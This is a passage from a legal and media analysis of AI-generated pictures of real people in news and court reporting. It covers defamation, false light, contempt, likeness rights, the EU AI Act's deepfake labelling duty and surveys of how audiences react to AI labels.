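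Hale's existing reputation is another obstacle, because readers already know that prosecutors accuse him of murder. Some American courts deny damages when a falsehood adds little to the harm done by the rest of an article, and *Masson* let each state decide whether to follow that rule. England has required proof of serious harm since the Defamation Act 2013. Tedone (2026), in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, thinks that serious harm could be difficult to prove when only a few people see an AI falsehood, especially if they recognise that it may be wrong. Far more people would see a newspaper's picture, but the newspaper could still argue that its label had warned them.

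Nekima Levy Armstrong would have a better argument on harm than Hale, because the White House called her a "far-left agitator" in the caption to its altered picture of her. But she would have trouble suing, because US law bars libel claims against the federal government.

### What the editors knew

American law usually requires a private person to prove at least negligence, meaning the publisher failed to take reasonable care. Public officials and public figures must prove actual malice by clear and convincing evidence. Actual malice means that the publisher knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was, and it does not require spite. Standing trial does not automatically make someone a public figure, so Hale would probably need to prove only negligence. Sean Combs, who was famous long before his arrest, would need to prove actual malice. English law does not require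 the claimant to prove fault, though a publisher can defend itself by showing that it reasonably believed publication was in the public interest.

The newspaper that showed Hale sobbing knew that nobody had seen him do so, whereas reporters who get a story wrong usually believe it. If an editor asked the software to make him "more upset", the prompt might survive as a written record of that choice.

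Even so, a publisher can know that a picture is invented without meaning to deceive anyone. In the Ninth Circuit's *Hoffman v. Capital Cities/ABC, Incorporated* (2001), the actor Dustin Hoffman sued Los Angeles Magazine over a digitally altered still from the film *Tootsie*. The magazine had kept his head and replaced his body with a male model's in a new designer dress. A trial judge awarded him $3 million. The appeals court reversed the award because Hoffman had not shown that the editors meant readers to think the body was his. The magazine had mentioned the digital work on several pages and had printed the original stills right after the altered ones. Hoffman had sued mainly under the right of publicity, which the next section covers, but the court applied the actual malice standard from defamation law.

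A clear label would therefore protect the newspaper better against Combs than against Hale. Combs would have to prove that the editors knew the picture would mislead readers or recklessly ignored that risk, while Hale could argue that a careful editor would have foreseen it.

Newsrooms that publish somebody else's fake usually believe it is real, which makes actual malice hard to prove. Whether they were negligent then depends on what they checked. Many American courts excuse a newspaper that reprints a reputable agency's material without substantial changes and has no reason to doubt it. Germany has a similar agency privilege, which ends when editors have concrete reasons for doubt. The privilege does not protect details the newspaper adds, or a picture the newspaper leaves online after learning that it is false. The Berliner Morgenpost could have relied on the privilege for the fake Maduro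 photograph until AFP's warning. MS NOW could not have made the same argument about Pretti's portrait, because it took the picture from the internet.

Outside the agency cases, publishers who do not check take a serious risk. In August 2026 an Alabama jury awarded a basketball player $9.25 million because the New York Times had wrongly placed him at the scene of a fatal shooting (ESPN, *Jury rules N.Y. Times defamed Bama hoops player*, 2026). The case did not involve AI, but a synthetic image could also wrongly place someone at a scene.

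China has already had a case about AI text. A social media user asked AI to write a script about a livestreamer's death and used it in a video accusing the livestreamer's agency of pushing him to keep working when he was ill. In defence, the user submitted a screen recording of the AI writing the script from articles it found online. According to its case note, the Beijing Internet Court (2026) held that a user who publishes AI material must verify it, and ordered the defendant to apologise and pay damages.

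### Captions and misleading pictures

The leading English case on captions arose after the News of the World published pictures from a pornographic computer game. The game's makers had put the faces of Anne Charleston and Ian Smith, who played Madge and Harold Bishop in the soap opera *Neighbours*, on other people's bodies. The headline asked what Harold was up to with "our Madge", but the article explained that the actors were unwitting victims of the game's makers.

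The House of Lords rejected the actors' claim, as Tan reported in *Libel cannot be based on just the headlines* (1995). The actors conceded that the publication as a whole was not defamatory, but argued that many people would have read only the headlines and looked at the photographs. In English libel law, a publication has one meaning, which is what an ordinary, reasonable reader would take from all of it. A claimant therefore cannot rely on what readers who skipped the text would have understood.

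Not every disclaimer is enough, however. According to the case summary *Charleston and Another v News Group Newspapers Ltd and Another*, Lord Nicholls warned that publishers who print defamatory headlines are "playing with fire", since an ordinary reader may not notice a correction further down the article, particularly on another page. The Independent reported that the Court of Appeal had said much the same about disclaimers in less than obvious places.

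American courts also read the publication as a whole, but they are more willing to let a jury decide whether readers would have found the correction. A week after O.J. Simpson's acquittal, the National Examiner ran the front-page headline "COPS THINK KATO DID IT!" above a line about perjury. The police did not suspect Kato Kaelin, Simpson's house guest, of the murders. In *Brian "Kato" Kaelin v. Globe* (1998), the Ninth Circuit held that a jury could find that the harmless article 17 pages inside did not correct the impression left by the cover. An editor had admitted he was a bit concerned about the headline.

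The Ninth Circuit reached a similar result over a photograph in *Solano v. Playgirl, Inc* (2002). Playgirl put the *Baywatch* actor Jose Solano on its cover, shirtless, beside headlines about "exposed" stars and centrefolds. Inside, he appeared fully clothed in a short profile on page 21. The magazine was sold in plastic wrap, so shoppers could see only the cover. Staff testified that colleagues had warned that the cover implied nudity, and a jury could treat that testimony as evidence of actual malice.

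Hale's caption is directly under his picture, a much better position than page 17 or page 21. Online, though, a search result or social media preview may show the picture without its caption, much as a wrapped magazine shows only its cover. A notice inside the picture would avoid most of that problem.

The wording of the caption matters as much as its position. In *Charleston*, the text denied the damaging suggestion that the actors had willingly posed. The caption on Hale's picture does not deny that he sobbed, so even a reader who saw it could be misled. A caption that fully corrected the false impression would have to add that Hale had sat calmly, and a newspaper that wrote this would have no good reason to publish the picture.

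### False light

Some American states allow a separate claim called false light, for publicity that gives a false and highly offensive impression of someone. The claim protects people's feelings as well as their reputations, so a picture can support one even if it makes no one think worse of its subject. That would help Hale, whose tears may not have damaged his reputation.

The Supreme Court ruled on a re-enactment in *Time, Inc. v. Hill* (1967). Escaped convicts had held the Hill family hostage in their home in 1952 but treated them politely. Life magazine later presented a play with violent scenes as a re-enactment of the family's ordeal and photographed the actors in the house. The Court held that the family could not recover damages for a false report on a matter of public interest unless the magazine knew it was false or recklessly disregarded the truth. A newspaper that stages a scene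 with AI might therefore escape liability if it honestly believed the scene was accurate.

Margaret Cantrell's case is closer to Hale's, because the reporter invented her expression. After her husband died in a bridge collapse, a reporter for Cleveland's Plain Dealer visited her home while she was out, then wrote that she wore "the same mask of non-expression" as at the funeral. In *Cantrell v. Forest City Publishing Co.* (1974), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that the jury was entitled to find the reporter and his publisher liable. It cleared the photographer, who testified without contradiction that his pictures were fair and accurate.

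An editor who generates a picture of Hale sobbing invents his expression, as the Plain Dealer reporter invented Cantrell's in words. But the Plain Dealer presented its description as an eyewitness account, while Hale's newspaper disclosed that it had used AI. Hale would also have to convince a jury that a picture of him crying was highly offensive. Justice Douglas, dissenting in *Cantrell*, feared that damages for this kind of mistake would deter reporters from covering the news, since they often have little time to check facts. Hale's newspaper would find it hard to use that argument, because meeting a deadline doesn't require inventing a defendant's expression.

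Where the trial takes place also matters. New York and Texas, where juries tried Combs and Karmelo Anthony, do not recognise false light claims.

### Fair report privilege

Newspapers could hardly cover trials if they had to prove every accusation made in court. The fair report privilege protects accurate reports of official proceedings, even when they repeat false statements made there. If a witness falsely testifies that Hale boasted about the killing, a newspaper can report the testimony without being liable for it.

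The privilege would not protect Hale's picture in the same way, because the falsehood came from the newspaper, not from anything said or done in court. A court would ask whether the report as a whole gave a substantially accurate account of the hearing. The picture would probably lose the privilege if the error were serious enough to be defamatory, whereas a minor error, such as the wrong tie, would not matter. The newspaper might argue that all court reporting, including a courtroom sketch, is selective, but a selective report can be accurate only if the things it shows took place.

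The transcript was therefore the safest part of Law&Crime's Combs videos. If Jane's testimony about Combs had been false, the network could still have used the privilege to defend an accurate re-enactment of her words. It would have been harder to use the privilege to defend a scowl that its software gave him as she spoke.

In England, fair, accurate and contemporaneous reports of public court hearings have absolute privilege against defamation claims, even if the publisher acts out of spite. A newspaper that invents a defendant's reaction risks losing that protection for the invented part.

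### The same picture of a politician

Suppose the newspaper publishes the same kind of picture of a state governor, showing her sobbing at a closed budget meeting where she was in fact calm. It is as false as Hale's picture and could do her more harm, since voters may think a governor who breaks down over a budget is unfit for office.

Her claim would still be harder to win in the United States because, as a public official, she would have to prove actual malice. The editors knew they had invented the scene, so the case would depend on what they expected readers to believe. A prominent caption would be strong evidence for the paper, as it was in *Hoffman*. If the editors had published the picture after colleagues warned them that readers would think she had really cried, the case would be more like *Solano*.

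The newspaper would have another defence if the picture were satire. *Hustler Magazine v. Falwell* (1988) concerned a mock advertisement, labelled a parody in small print, in which the preacher Jerry Falwell described drunken sex with his mother. The jury rejected his libel claim because nobody could reasonably have taken the advertisement as fact, but awarded him damages for emotional distress. The Supreme Court unanimously overturned the award, partly to protect the long tradition of harsh political cartoons. By that standard, a cartoon of the governor filling a swimming pool with tears would be protected in the United States, whether a person or software drew it. *Falwell* offers less protection for the realistic picture because readers could believe it.

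German judges have taken a stricter view of satire that looks like a photograph. A business magazine put the head of Ron Sommer, then chief executive of Deutsche Telekom, on another man's body and slightly stretched his face. In 2005 the Federal Constitutional Court held that readers could recognise the montage as satire but would take the stretched face for his real appearance, so the magazine could not defend that change as satire. The governor could make the same argument about an AI cartoon that altered her face in a way readers would not notice.

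### Lawsuits so far

Nobody appears to have sued a news organisation for defamation in 2025 or 2026 over an AI picture it published. Private settlements rarely become public, so some complaints may have gone unnoticed. The main cases also had few likely claimants. Georgie Purcell accepted Nine's apology. Pretti, Pelkey and Joaquin Oliver were dead, and English law and the laws of nearly all US states do not allow defamation claims over statements made about people after their death.

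The closest case is Doe v. xAI, filed against the AI company in a federal court in California in January 2026. According to the law firm Quinn Emanuel, it includes a defamation claim that AI images gave the false impression that real people "were actually photographed" in a revealing or sexualised way. Hale could not make quite the same argument, because the caption discloses that the picture is not a photograph.

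Most of the other disputes concern text. Yam News (2026), a Taiwanese news site, reviewed five in November, all about chatbots or AI search summaries that had invented crimes or lawsuits. The activist Robby Starbuck settled with Meta, and in July 2026 a Delaware judge let his case against Google proceed. Mark Walters, a radio host, lost his case against OpenAI in 2025, partly because the journalist who saw ChatGPT's false claim about him did not believe it. A newspaper would find that defense harder to use, because its readers generally expect to believe what it publishes.

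### Section 41 and the place where the picture was made

Courts also have their own rules about pictures, which can apply even if a picture harms nobody's reputation. In England and Wales, section 41 of the Criminal Justice Act 1925 makes it an offence to photograph a judge, juror, witness or party in court, or to make a portrait or sketch of them there for publication. Publishing a picture made in breach of the section is also an offence. The ban covers the court building and its precincts, and people entering or leaving them.

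Whether section 41 applies therefore depends on where someone makes the picture. If Hale's trial were in London and an editor generated the image at the newspaper's office from a police photograph, the section would probably not apply. A reporter who typed the prompt in court could be making a portrait there. If somebody secretly photographed Hale in the courtroom and the paper published an AI-generated version of that photograph, the version might count as a reproduction of an illegal picture. No court appears to have applied section 41 to generative AI, so these are readings of the text.

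Parliament wrote section 41 of the Criminal Justice Act 1925 to restrict photography and sketching in court, and it has an odd result when applied to AI. The court artist Priscilla Coleman has to leave the courtroom before she can draw what she saw there, while an editor who never attended can generate an image of the same hearing without breaking the rule.

### Contempt of court

Publishing a picture can also break English law by threatening the fairness of a trial. Under the Contempt of Court Act 1981, a publisher can be guilty of contempt without intending harm if a publication creates a substantial risk of serious prejudice to active proceedings. Criminal proceedings usually become active when the police arrest someone. Fair and accurate reports of public hearings, published promptly and in good faith, are exempt.

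In 2011 the High Court found the publishers of the Daily Mail and The Sun in contempt because their websites showed a murder defendant holding a pistol during his trial. The photograph was real, and the trial went ahead with the same jury. The judges had to consider the risk at the time of publication, not whether a juror had seen the picture.

Hale's tears would be less dangerous than that pistol. Jurors who had watched him sit calmly would know the picture was wrong, and it contains no new evidence. The risk would be greater if an AI picture showed Hale committing the crime or holding a weapon the judge had kept from the jury, or if it appeared before the trial, when future jurors have nothing to compare it with. Because the sob is inaccurate, the newspaper could not rely on the exemption for court reports.

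American judges have far less power over what the press publishes. In *Bridges v. California* (1941), the Supreme Court severely limited judges' power to punish comment on pending cases, and in *Nebraska Press Association v. Stuart* (1976) it rejected an order that kept the press from reporting a murder suspect's confession before trial. Judges are expected to protect the jury by other means, such as questioning potential jurors, moving the trial, or isolating the jury. Law&Crime could therefore publish its re-creations during the Combs trial, and Judge Subramanian would have had great difficulty ordering the network to stop.

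### Jurors and anonymous witnesses

Judges can protect jurors from artists in the courtroom more easily than from AI pictures made elsewhere. The judge at R. Kelly's trial, for example, barred an artist for drawing jurors' expressions. If an AI picture showed jurors' real faces, an English court could treat it as contempt, particularly if it exposed the jurors to pressure. Made-up faces carry less risk, as long as nobody mistakes them for the real jurors.

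English law gives complainants in sexual offence cases lifelong anonymity. The Sexual Offences (Amendment) Act 1992 forbids publishing anything likely to lead the public to identify them, including a picture. The Act defines a picture as "a likeness however produced", which is broad enough to cover AI-generated images. A newspaper that generated a complainant's face from her real photograph could commit an offence even if it withheld her name and labelled the picture as AI-generated. An invented face would be safer for her, but readers might take it for a clue and accuse a stranger who looked like it. Law&Crime avoided both problems by not showing Jane's face.

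### The presumption of innocence in Europe

The European Convention on Human Rights guarantees that everyone charged with a crime is presumed innocent until proved guilty. This rule mainly binds the state. In *Allenet de Ribemont v. France* (1995), the European Court of Human Rights found a violation because senior police officers, before any court had tried the man, had told a press conference that he had instigated a murder. A 2016 EU directive also requires member states to stop public authorities from referring to suspects as guilty before a verdict, and limits the use of handcuffs and other restraints when presenting suspects in public.

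A government that published an AI picture of Hale sobbing, captioned "killer breaks down", would therefore have a serious legal problem in Europe. National law mostly governs newspapers. France goes further than many countries, because its Civil Code lets anyone publicly presented as guilty before conviction ask a judge to order a correction. Hale could do so if the article and the picture together presented his tears as a confession.

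A French press law also punishes publishing, without consent, an image of an identifiable suspect in handcuffs before conviction. Because the law refers to an image, not a photograph, it could cover a synthetic image of Hale in handcuffs he never wore.

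## Likeness rights and labelling laws

Martin Hale, the imaginary defendant whom a newspaper showed sobbing in court, may have no claim in defamation, because a picture of him crying doesn't harm his reputation. He could instead try likeness rights, which let people control some uses of their face, body or voice whether or not the use harms their reputation. These rights are weak against news organisations in the United States and stronger in Europe. Labelling laws protect the audience, so a publisher can break one even if the person shown likes the picture.

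### The American right of publicity

In 1902 New York's highest court rejected a claim by Abigail Roberson, whose face a flour company had printed on thousands of advertising posters without asking her. The decision was so unpopular that the next year the legislature passed a law, still in force, that forbids using a living person's name, portrait or picture for advertising or trade without written consent. Many other states have since adopted similar rules, known as the "right of publicity", by statute or court decision.

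Likeness rights have a broad exception for news. California's statute covers the use of a likeness on products or in advertising, and expressly exempts news, public affairs and sports reports. New York's courts reached much the same result by reading the word "trade" in that state's statute narrowly. Selling a newspaper with a defendant's face on the front page doesn't count as trade, though selling a mug with the same face on it would.

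In New York the exception applies even to misleading pictures. The magazine YM used photographs of a 14-year-old model to illustrate a letter from a girl who had got drunk and had sex with three boys, and readers could easily have thought that the model wrote it. In *Messenger v. Gruner + Jahr* (2000), the state's highest court rejected the model's claim because the subject was newsworthy, the photographs had a real connection to it, and the column was not a disguised advertisement. Hale would probably lose in New York for the same reasons, since a picture of him plainly has a connection to a report of his trial, even if the sob is invented.

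An older case offers him a little hope. John Binns, a ship's radio operator, became famous for calling for help after a collision at sea in 1909, and the Vitagraph film company staged the rescue in a studio with an actor playing him. In *Binns v. Vitagraph* (1913) the same court let Binns recover damages, and held that a "picture" under the statute could be any representation of a person, not just a photograph. That definition comes close to describing an AI re-creation. But in *Messenger* the court limited the case to works so heavily invented that they merely trade on someone's name. The YouTube videos that falsely showed Oprah Winfrey and Jim Carrey testifying against Sean Combs might qualify, but one false expression in an otherwise accurate trial report probably would not.

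Christopher Porco, who was convicted of murdering his father, sued over a television film about his case. A New York appeals court rejected his claim in 2021, partly because the film gave a broadly accurate account of the crime and trial, and partly because it was labelled as a dramatisation with some invented characters and events. Law&Crime could make at least as strong a defence of its Combs videos, which took every word from the transcript and carried a disclaimer.

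### *De Havilland v. FX*

The best-known decision on dramatised portrayals concerns the actress Olivia de Havilland. In 2017 the television network FX broadcast *Feud*, a series about the rivalry between Bette Davis and Joan Crawford, in which Catherine Zeta-Jones played de Havilland for less than 17 minutes. Nobody had asked de Havilland, then 100, for permission. She sued under the right of publicity and for false light, objecting among other things that the series showed her giving an interview she had never given.

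The trial judge let the case go ahead, reasoning that FX had tried to make the portrayal as realistic as possible and so had added too little of its own to earn constitutional protection. The California Court of Appeal reversed her decision in 2018. It said that under her reasoning, a more accurate portrayal would have weaker protection, and the subject of any docudrama could demand payment or block the production. A person portrayed in such a work, the court wrote, "does not own history". It also rejected the false light claim, finding that viewers know docudramas contain imagined conversations and that the invented interview was not highly offensive.

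Much of this reasoning would apply to generative AI. The court was protecting stories about real people, and the case for that protection doesn't depend on whether an actor or a computer-generated likeness portrays them. If Combs could block an AI re-creation because it showed him, he could block a film for the same reason.

The court's reasoning about what viewers know applies less well to AI-generated depictions. Viewers of *Feud* knew that Zeta-Jones was playing de Havilland, but a synthetic Combs might pass for the real one. California courts have also been less willing to protect exact digital copies. In *No Doubt v. Activision* (2011), an appeals court allowed a rock band to sue a video game maker over realistic avatars that performed songs, because the game showed the musicians doing exactly what had made them famous. This decision would not be a newsroom's main concern, though, because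 a game is a product and news reports have the statutory exemption.

### Digital replica laws

Several states have since passed laws specifically about digital replicas, or realistic computer-made copies of a person. New York's, passed in 2020, covers dead performers. Tennessee's ELVIS Act of 2024 protects the voice as well as the face. A California law in force since 2025 requires consent from a dead celebrity's heirs before anyone uses a digital replica in a film, programme or recording, and sets damages of at least $10,000 for violations.

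California's law exempts news. It also exempts documentary and biographical works, even partly fictional ones, unless they create the false impression that the person really took part. That condition sensibly distinguishes an actor's portrayal, such as Zeta-Jones's, from a synthetic face. It would not have helped anyone who disliked Jim Acosta's interview with the AI version of Joaquin Oliver, because these laws give control to the heirs, and Oliver's parents had arranged the interview.

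In Congress, the NO FAKES Act would create a national likeness right for everyone, living or dead. The version its sponsors reintroduced in April 2025 covers "highly realistic" replicas, so it would not cover a cartoon-like portrait. It would cover a realistic picture of Hale, but the bill exempts a genuine news report if the replica is the report's subject or is materially relevant to it. A defendant's face is relevant to his trial, and the exemption does not expressly require the replica to show his real expression. Hale would therefore have to argue that a report with an invented sob is not genuine news.

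### German image law and the Strasbourg court

A German law of 1907 generally forbids publishing a person's portrait without their consent. Germany passed it after two photographers broke into the room where Otto von Bismarck lay dead. For ten years after a person's death, the relatives must consent instead. Pictures from "contemporary history", which includes most important news, are exempt unless publication would violate a legitimate interest of the person shown.

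A portrait in this sense need not be a photograph. Germany's Federal Court of Justice has applied the rule to a lookalike who re-created Marlene Dietrich's famous scene from *The Blue Angel*. A recognisable AI picture should therefore count as a portrait, whatever its style. In 2025 a Berlin court ordered a YouTuber to pay the dubbing actor Manfred Lehmann €4,000 for using an AI imitation of his voice in political videos.

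In Germany's counterpart to *de Havilland*, the person depicted won. In 1973 the Federal Constitutional Court stopped the broadcaster ZDF from showing a docudrama about the murder of soldiers at Lebach. The film named an accomplice who was about to leave prison, showed his picture and had an actor play him, and the court gave priority to his return to society. In 2009, however, the Federal Court of Justice allowed a feature film closely based on the crimes of Armin Meiwes, a convicted killer and cannibal, over his objection.

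National courts in Europe also have to balance privacy against press freedom under the European Convention on Human Rights. The leading cases concern Princess Caroline of Monaco, who sued over German magazine photographs of her private life. In *Von Hannover v. Germany (No. 2)* (2012), the European Court of Human Rights listed what courts should weigh:

- whether the picture contributes to a debate of general interest
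- how well known the person is, and what the report is about
- how the person has behaved towards the press before
- the content, form and consequences of the publication
- the circumstances in which the photograph was taken

In *Von Hannover v. Germany (No. 2)*, the European Court of Human Rights found that Germany had not violated Princess Caroline of Monaco's rights by allowing the publication of a holiday photograph that illustrated an article about her father's illness. In *Axel Springer AG v. Germany*, a judgment issued the same day about coverage of an actor's arrest, the court added the truth of the information to the factors for balancing privacy against freedom of expression.

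Hale would have a good argument on several of these points. His trial is a matter of general interest, but an invented expression adds nothing to the public's understanding of it. He is not a public figure, and the picture is untrue.

Norway's courts fined the editors of two newspapers over photographs, taken without her consent, of a woman leaving a courthouse in tears just after her conviction over a triple murder. In *Egeland and Hanseid v. Norway* (2009), the European Court of Human Rights held that the fines did not violate press freedom. A newspaper that published an AI-generated image of such a scene could argue that it had not intruded on anyone's real distress, but it would have to explain why it had fabricated the tears.

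The imaginary governor shown sobbing at her budget meeting would have less privacy to protect, because the public has a legitimate interest in her conduct in office. She would have to argue mainly that the picture is false. If the paper published a cartoon of her instead, German law would still treat a recognisable drawing as her portrait but would normally allow it as satire.

### Denmark's proposal

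In 2025, Denmark's government proposed changing copyright law so that people could object when somebody published a realistic digital imitation of their features, such as their appearance or voice, without consent. The protection would last until 50 years after death and would generally not apply to caricature, satire or parody. The government planned for the rules to take effect on 31 March 2026.

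This would be simpler for Hale than German law because he would not first have to show that publication harmed a legitimate interest. He would still have to address press freedom under the Convention, which no copyright act can remove.

A Dutch member of parliament, Rosemarijn Dral, published a related bill in October 2025. It would give everyone the right to forbid deepfakes of themselves, or permit them for payment, and the right would last until 70 years after death. Dral lost her seat soon afterwards, but the public consultation went ahead.

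### Petra Urban's drawing

A few months later, a Dutch case showed that copyright can already protect the artist. Petra Urban had drawn two Syrian brothers on trial over the death of their 18-year-old sister, Ryan. The Brabant branch of the PVV, Geert Wilders's anti-immigration party, used AI to give the brothers in her drawing angry faces and posted the result in a video on social media. The video stayed up for a day and a half. It disappeared from Instagram within 15 minutes of a reporter asking the party's provincial leader for comment, according to Omroep Brabant's *'Er wordt in mijn werk geknoeid'* (2026). Maikel Boon, a PVV member of parliament, later admitted making the picture.

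The Dutch journalists' union wrote to the PVV on Urban's behalf, and the party paid everything she asked for, which was her usual licence fee and a surcharge for violating her moral rights. These rights allow an artist to object to distortion of her work even after she has sold it. The party had altered the drawing and attached it to a political message she had not chosen. Urban told the union that the tampering itself bothered her most, because it undermined the reliability of her work.

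Boon told the newspaper De Telegraaf he had thought, wrongly, that copyright no longer applied to a manipulated image, and called what he did a "very stupid act", according to The News International's *Dutch court artist compensated over AI-manipulated sketches* (2026). Wilders, the leader of Boon's party, had earlier had to pay the Danish cartoonist Kurt Westergaard €7,500 for using a drawing without permission in his film *Fitna*, as DutchNews' *Wilders pays damages to Danish cartoonist* (2008) reported.

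Although the software had changed the brothers' faces, their legal position was much weaker than that of Urban, who only had to show that the drawing was hers. Dutch law lets the subject of a portrait object to publication only if he has a reasonable interest that outweighs the publisher's, and men convicted in a notorious case would struggle to show one. They would have almost no chance under the right of publicity in the United States, because a political video does not advertise a product.

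However, her claim depended on the party having started from her drawing. If Boon had typed a description of two angry defendants into an image generator, Urban would probably have had no claim, and the picture would have been just as unfair to the brothers. The payment was a settlement, so no court has ruled on her arguments.

An American artist would find it harder to claim the surcharge, because US law gives moral rights only to a narrow class of artworks and does not extend them to reproductions in newspapers or similar media. She could still sue over an unauthorised adaptation, but the defendant could argue fair use.

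### The EU's labelling duty

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required professional users of AI to disclose deepfakes. The Act defines a deepfake as an AI-made or AI-altered picture, video or sound recording that closely resembles real people, animals, things, places or events and "would falsely appear to a person to be authentic or truthful". Amendments that entered into force on 27 July postponed the Act's deadlines for high-risk systems but not the deadline for disclosing deepfakes, according to the law firm COBALT. Breaches can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

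The European Commission's (2026) guidelines on Article 50, published in July, interpret the definition of a deepfake broadly. The person depicted need not exist, as long as they plausibly could, so Law&Crime's "composite" jurors would count. The publisher need not intend to deceive, and it is enough if part of the foreseeable audience, such as children or elderly people, would be misled. Realism makes a picture more likely to be a deepfake but is not decisive.

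Minor edits fall outside the definition, and the guidelines mention colour correction, noise reduction and "cosmetic adjustments and enhancements" as possible examples. An edit described as an enhancement may still meet the definition, because the test is whether it affects how people judge the picture's authenticity or truth. The software that "enhanced" Alex Pretti's portrait, for example, gave him a different nose and shoulders. The Commission is also stricter about journalism than advertising. It accepts extended backgrounds in product advertisements, but warns that substantial AI editing of even the background in a news picture may matter.

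People must be able to see or hear the label without special tools, so an invisible watermark is not enough. The duty to label falls on whoever uses the AI system professionally. A newspaper has to label a picture it generates, but not a fake it unknowingly prints from somebody else, because it has not used the system. Most newsroom rules have the same gap. On that wording, Article 50 would not have applied to the Berliner Morgenpost when it printed the fake Maduro photograph. It also does not apply to private individuals who make fakes for fun.

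A voluntary code of practice, announced in the European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026), gives more detail. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, signatories promise to place an icon or label where people will notice it at once, normally inside the content itself. A newspaper that had signed the code could not rely on a caption under Hale's picture, since readers lose the caption when somebody copies the image.

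### Satire, and text that an editor has checked

The Act has a lighter rule for deepfakes in "evidently" artistic, creative, satirical or fictional works. The publisher must still disclose the use of AI, but in a way that does not spoil the work. The Commission's example is an altered image that puts a politician in a scene clearly meant to mock his policies. Newsrooms can seldom use this rule for reporting, because a picture that is both informative and creative requires the ordinary label.

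AI text on matters of public interest is fully exempt from labelling if a person has reviewed it and somebody takes editorial responsibility for it. The review must include fact-checking, so a spelling check or a quick approval does not count. The exemption is lost if AI makes substantial changes after the editor has signed off.

That exemption does not cover pictures. An editor who has carefully checked an AI-written article about Hale's trial may publish it without a notice, but she must label the AI-generated picture beside it, even if she checked that carefully too. The difference is defensible because she can check the article against her reporter's notes but has nothing to check an invented face against.

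### A courtroom scene and a cartoon-like portrait

Hale's picture is clearly a deepfake under Article 50, and the caption "AI-generated image" would probably satisfy the Act. The Act requires disclosure that AI made the picture, but not of which parts are untrue, so the caption would not need to mention that Hale had sat calmly.

A pastel sketch of the same scene is a harder case. The guidelines say that an AI cartoon of an existing image of a historical event is not a deepfake, but they also say that authenticity includes a picture's source and how it was made. A synthetic sketch that looks as if an artist drew it in the courtroom gives a false impression of both, as the fake drawing of Sam Bankman-Fried did. A careful publisher would label it.

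Viewers are less likely to mistake On the Docket's animated justices for real footage, although they might think the gestures are real. The project labels its videos anyway.

The New Yorker's portrait of Sam Altman, with faces floating around his head, would probably need no label in Europe, because the Commission excludes scenes that defy the laws of nature and have no potential to mislead. The Baltimore Sun's street scene with Mayor Scott shows nothing impossible, so a picture of that kind would need a label if it were realistic enough to fool some readers. The paper could use the lighter rule only if the satire were evident.

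The label itself would not benefit Altman or Scott. The Commission stresses that labelling a deepfake does not make it lawful, and that publishers must also respect data protection law and national rights over a person's image or voice. Scott would be unlikely to win a claim based on such rights in Europe, and even less likely to win one in Maryland, where a newspaper's cartoon of a mayor has about the strongest protection speech can have.

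### New York's bill on AI in news

The United States has no federal equivalent of Article 50. In New York, Senator Patricia Fahy and Assembly member Nily Rozic have sponsored the NY FAIR News Act, which would require news organisations to label material that generative AI had substantially created. An employee with editorial control would also have to review it before publication. The EU's rule doesn't require a label on text that has been properly reviewed, whereas the New York bill would require both review and a label.

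Such a law would face a serious constitutional challenge. In *Miami Herald v. Tornillo* (1974), the US Supreme Court struck down a Florida law that made newspapers print replies from candidates they had criticised, because the state may not dictate what a newspaper publishes. A short factual notice is a much smaller burden than a whole article, and supporters could compare it to the disclosures that advertisers must make. But courts give the government more room to regulate advertising than news.

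A California election law required parodies containing deceptive AI material to carry a notice in letters as large as the biggest text in the video. Christopher Kohls, who had made a parody of Kamala Harris's campaign advertising, sued, arguing that the notice would fill his screen. A federal judge blocked most of the law in October 2024. The EU's lighter rule for satire would have avoided the problem Kohls described, because it allows any disclosure that does not interfere with the audience's enjoyment of the work.

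## What audiences make of labelled AI pictures

Lawmakers who require labels and editors who caption AI pictures count on readers to notice the words and adjust their beliefs. Researchers have tested this mostly with social media posts and news articles, and hardly at all with pictures of people on trial. Their results suggest that labels slightly reduce belief in false pictures but also make people doubt accurate reporting.

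### What people say they would accept

For the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025*, YouGov surveyed about 2,000 people in each of six countries (Argentina, Denmark, France, Japan, the UK and the US) in June and July 2025. On average, 26% were comfortable with journalists using AI to create a realistic image when no real photograph is available, a situation close to a camera ban. Far more were comfortable with journalists using AI to check spelling and grammar (55%) or to translate (53%), but only 19% were comfortable with an artificial presenter or author.

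Some of the other 74% will have had no firm opinion, so not all of them objected. The question also didn't mention a label or who would be in the picture. Someone might accept a realistic image of a flooded street but dislike one of a defendant. People's answers also don't reliably predict what they watch, as the large audience for Law&Crime's Combs videos suggests.

More people now use AI, but they are no more comfortable with news made entirely by it. The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and News Report 2026* (2026) covers nine countries, including three new ones, Australia, Finland and Norway. *AI information gateway use grows, but audiences still reject AI-made news* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that 38% of respondents had used generative AI to get information in the past week, up from 24% in 2025. Only 12% were comfortable with news made entirely by AI, the same as in 2025, when 62% were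 comfortable with news made entirely by a human journalist. The averages cover different sets of countries, so small changes between the two years mean little.

Few people remember seeing a label. In 2025, 77% of people used news daily, but only 19% said they saw AI labels on news every day and another 9% every week. In the UK only 6% said they saw one daily, compared with about a third in Japan and Argentina. Simon (2026) reported in *AI is becoming an information gateway* that 24% of people across nine countries had seen an AI label in the past week. Surveys that rely on memory cannot show whether labels are rare or people overlook them.

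T. J. Thomson, who had written about Nine's alteration of Georgie Purcell's dress, interviewed 60 news consumers in Germany and Australia with his team. *News Audiences' Acceptance of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Journalism* (2026) describes the interviews and was published by CAIS, the German research centre where he was a fellow in 2024. In AIhub's *Generative AI is already being used in journalism* (2025), Thomson wrote that participants were most comfortable with journalists using AI to brainstorm or to enrich existing material. Most accepted AI-made icons for an infographic, but they were quite uncomfortable with an AI avatar presenting the news.

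Unlike an icon, an avatar has a face and a voice, so the contrast suggests that people mind AI more when it imitates a person. But Thomson also found that a majority were comfortable with journalists using AI to animate historical images, which is similar to what On the Docket does with the justices. People may be more relaxed about the distant past than about a politician or defendant in the news, but Thomson's summary does not show how they would react to either.

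For *Reality Re-Imag(in)ed*, Strikovic and Cools (2025) held four focus groups in October 2024 with 25 Dutch residents aged 19 to 50 to study how people judge AI-generated images in news. Most participants said they had rarely seen such images from news outlets and saw them mainly on Instagram and TikTok. Most also said they did not know how to tell them from real photographs, and they doubted that the benefits of using AI images in news were worth the risks.

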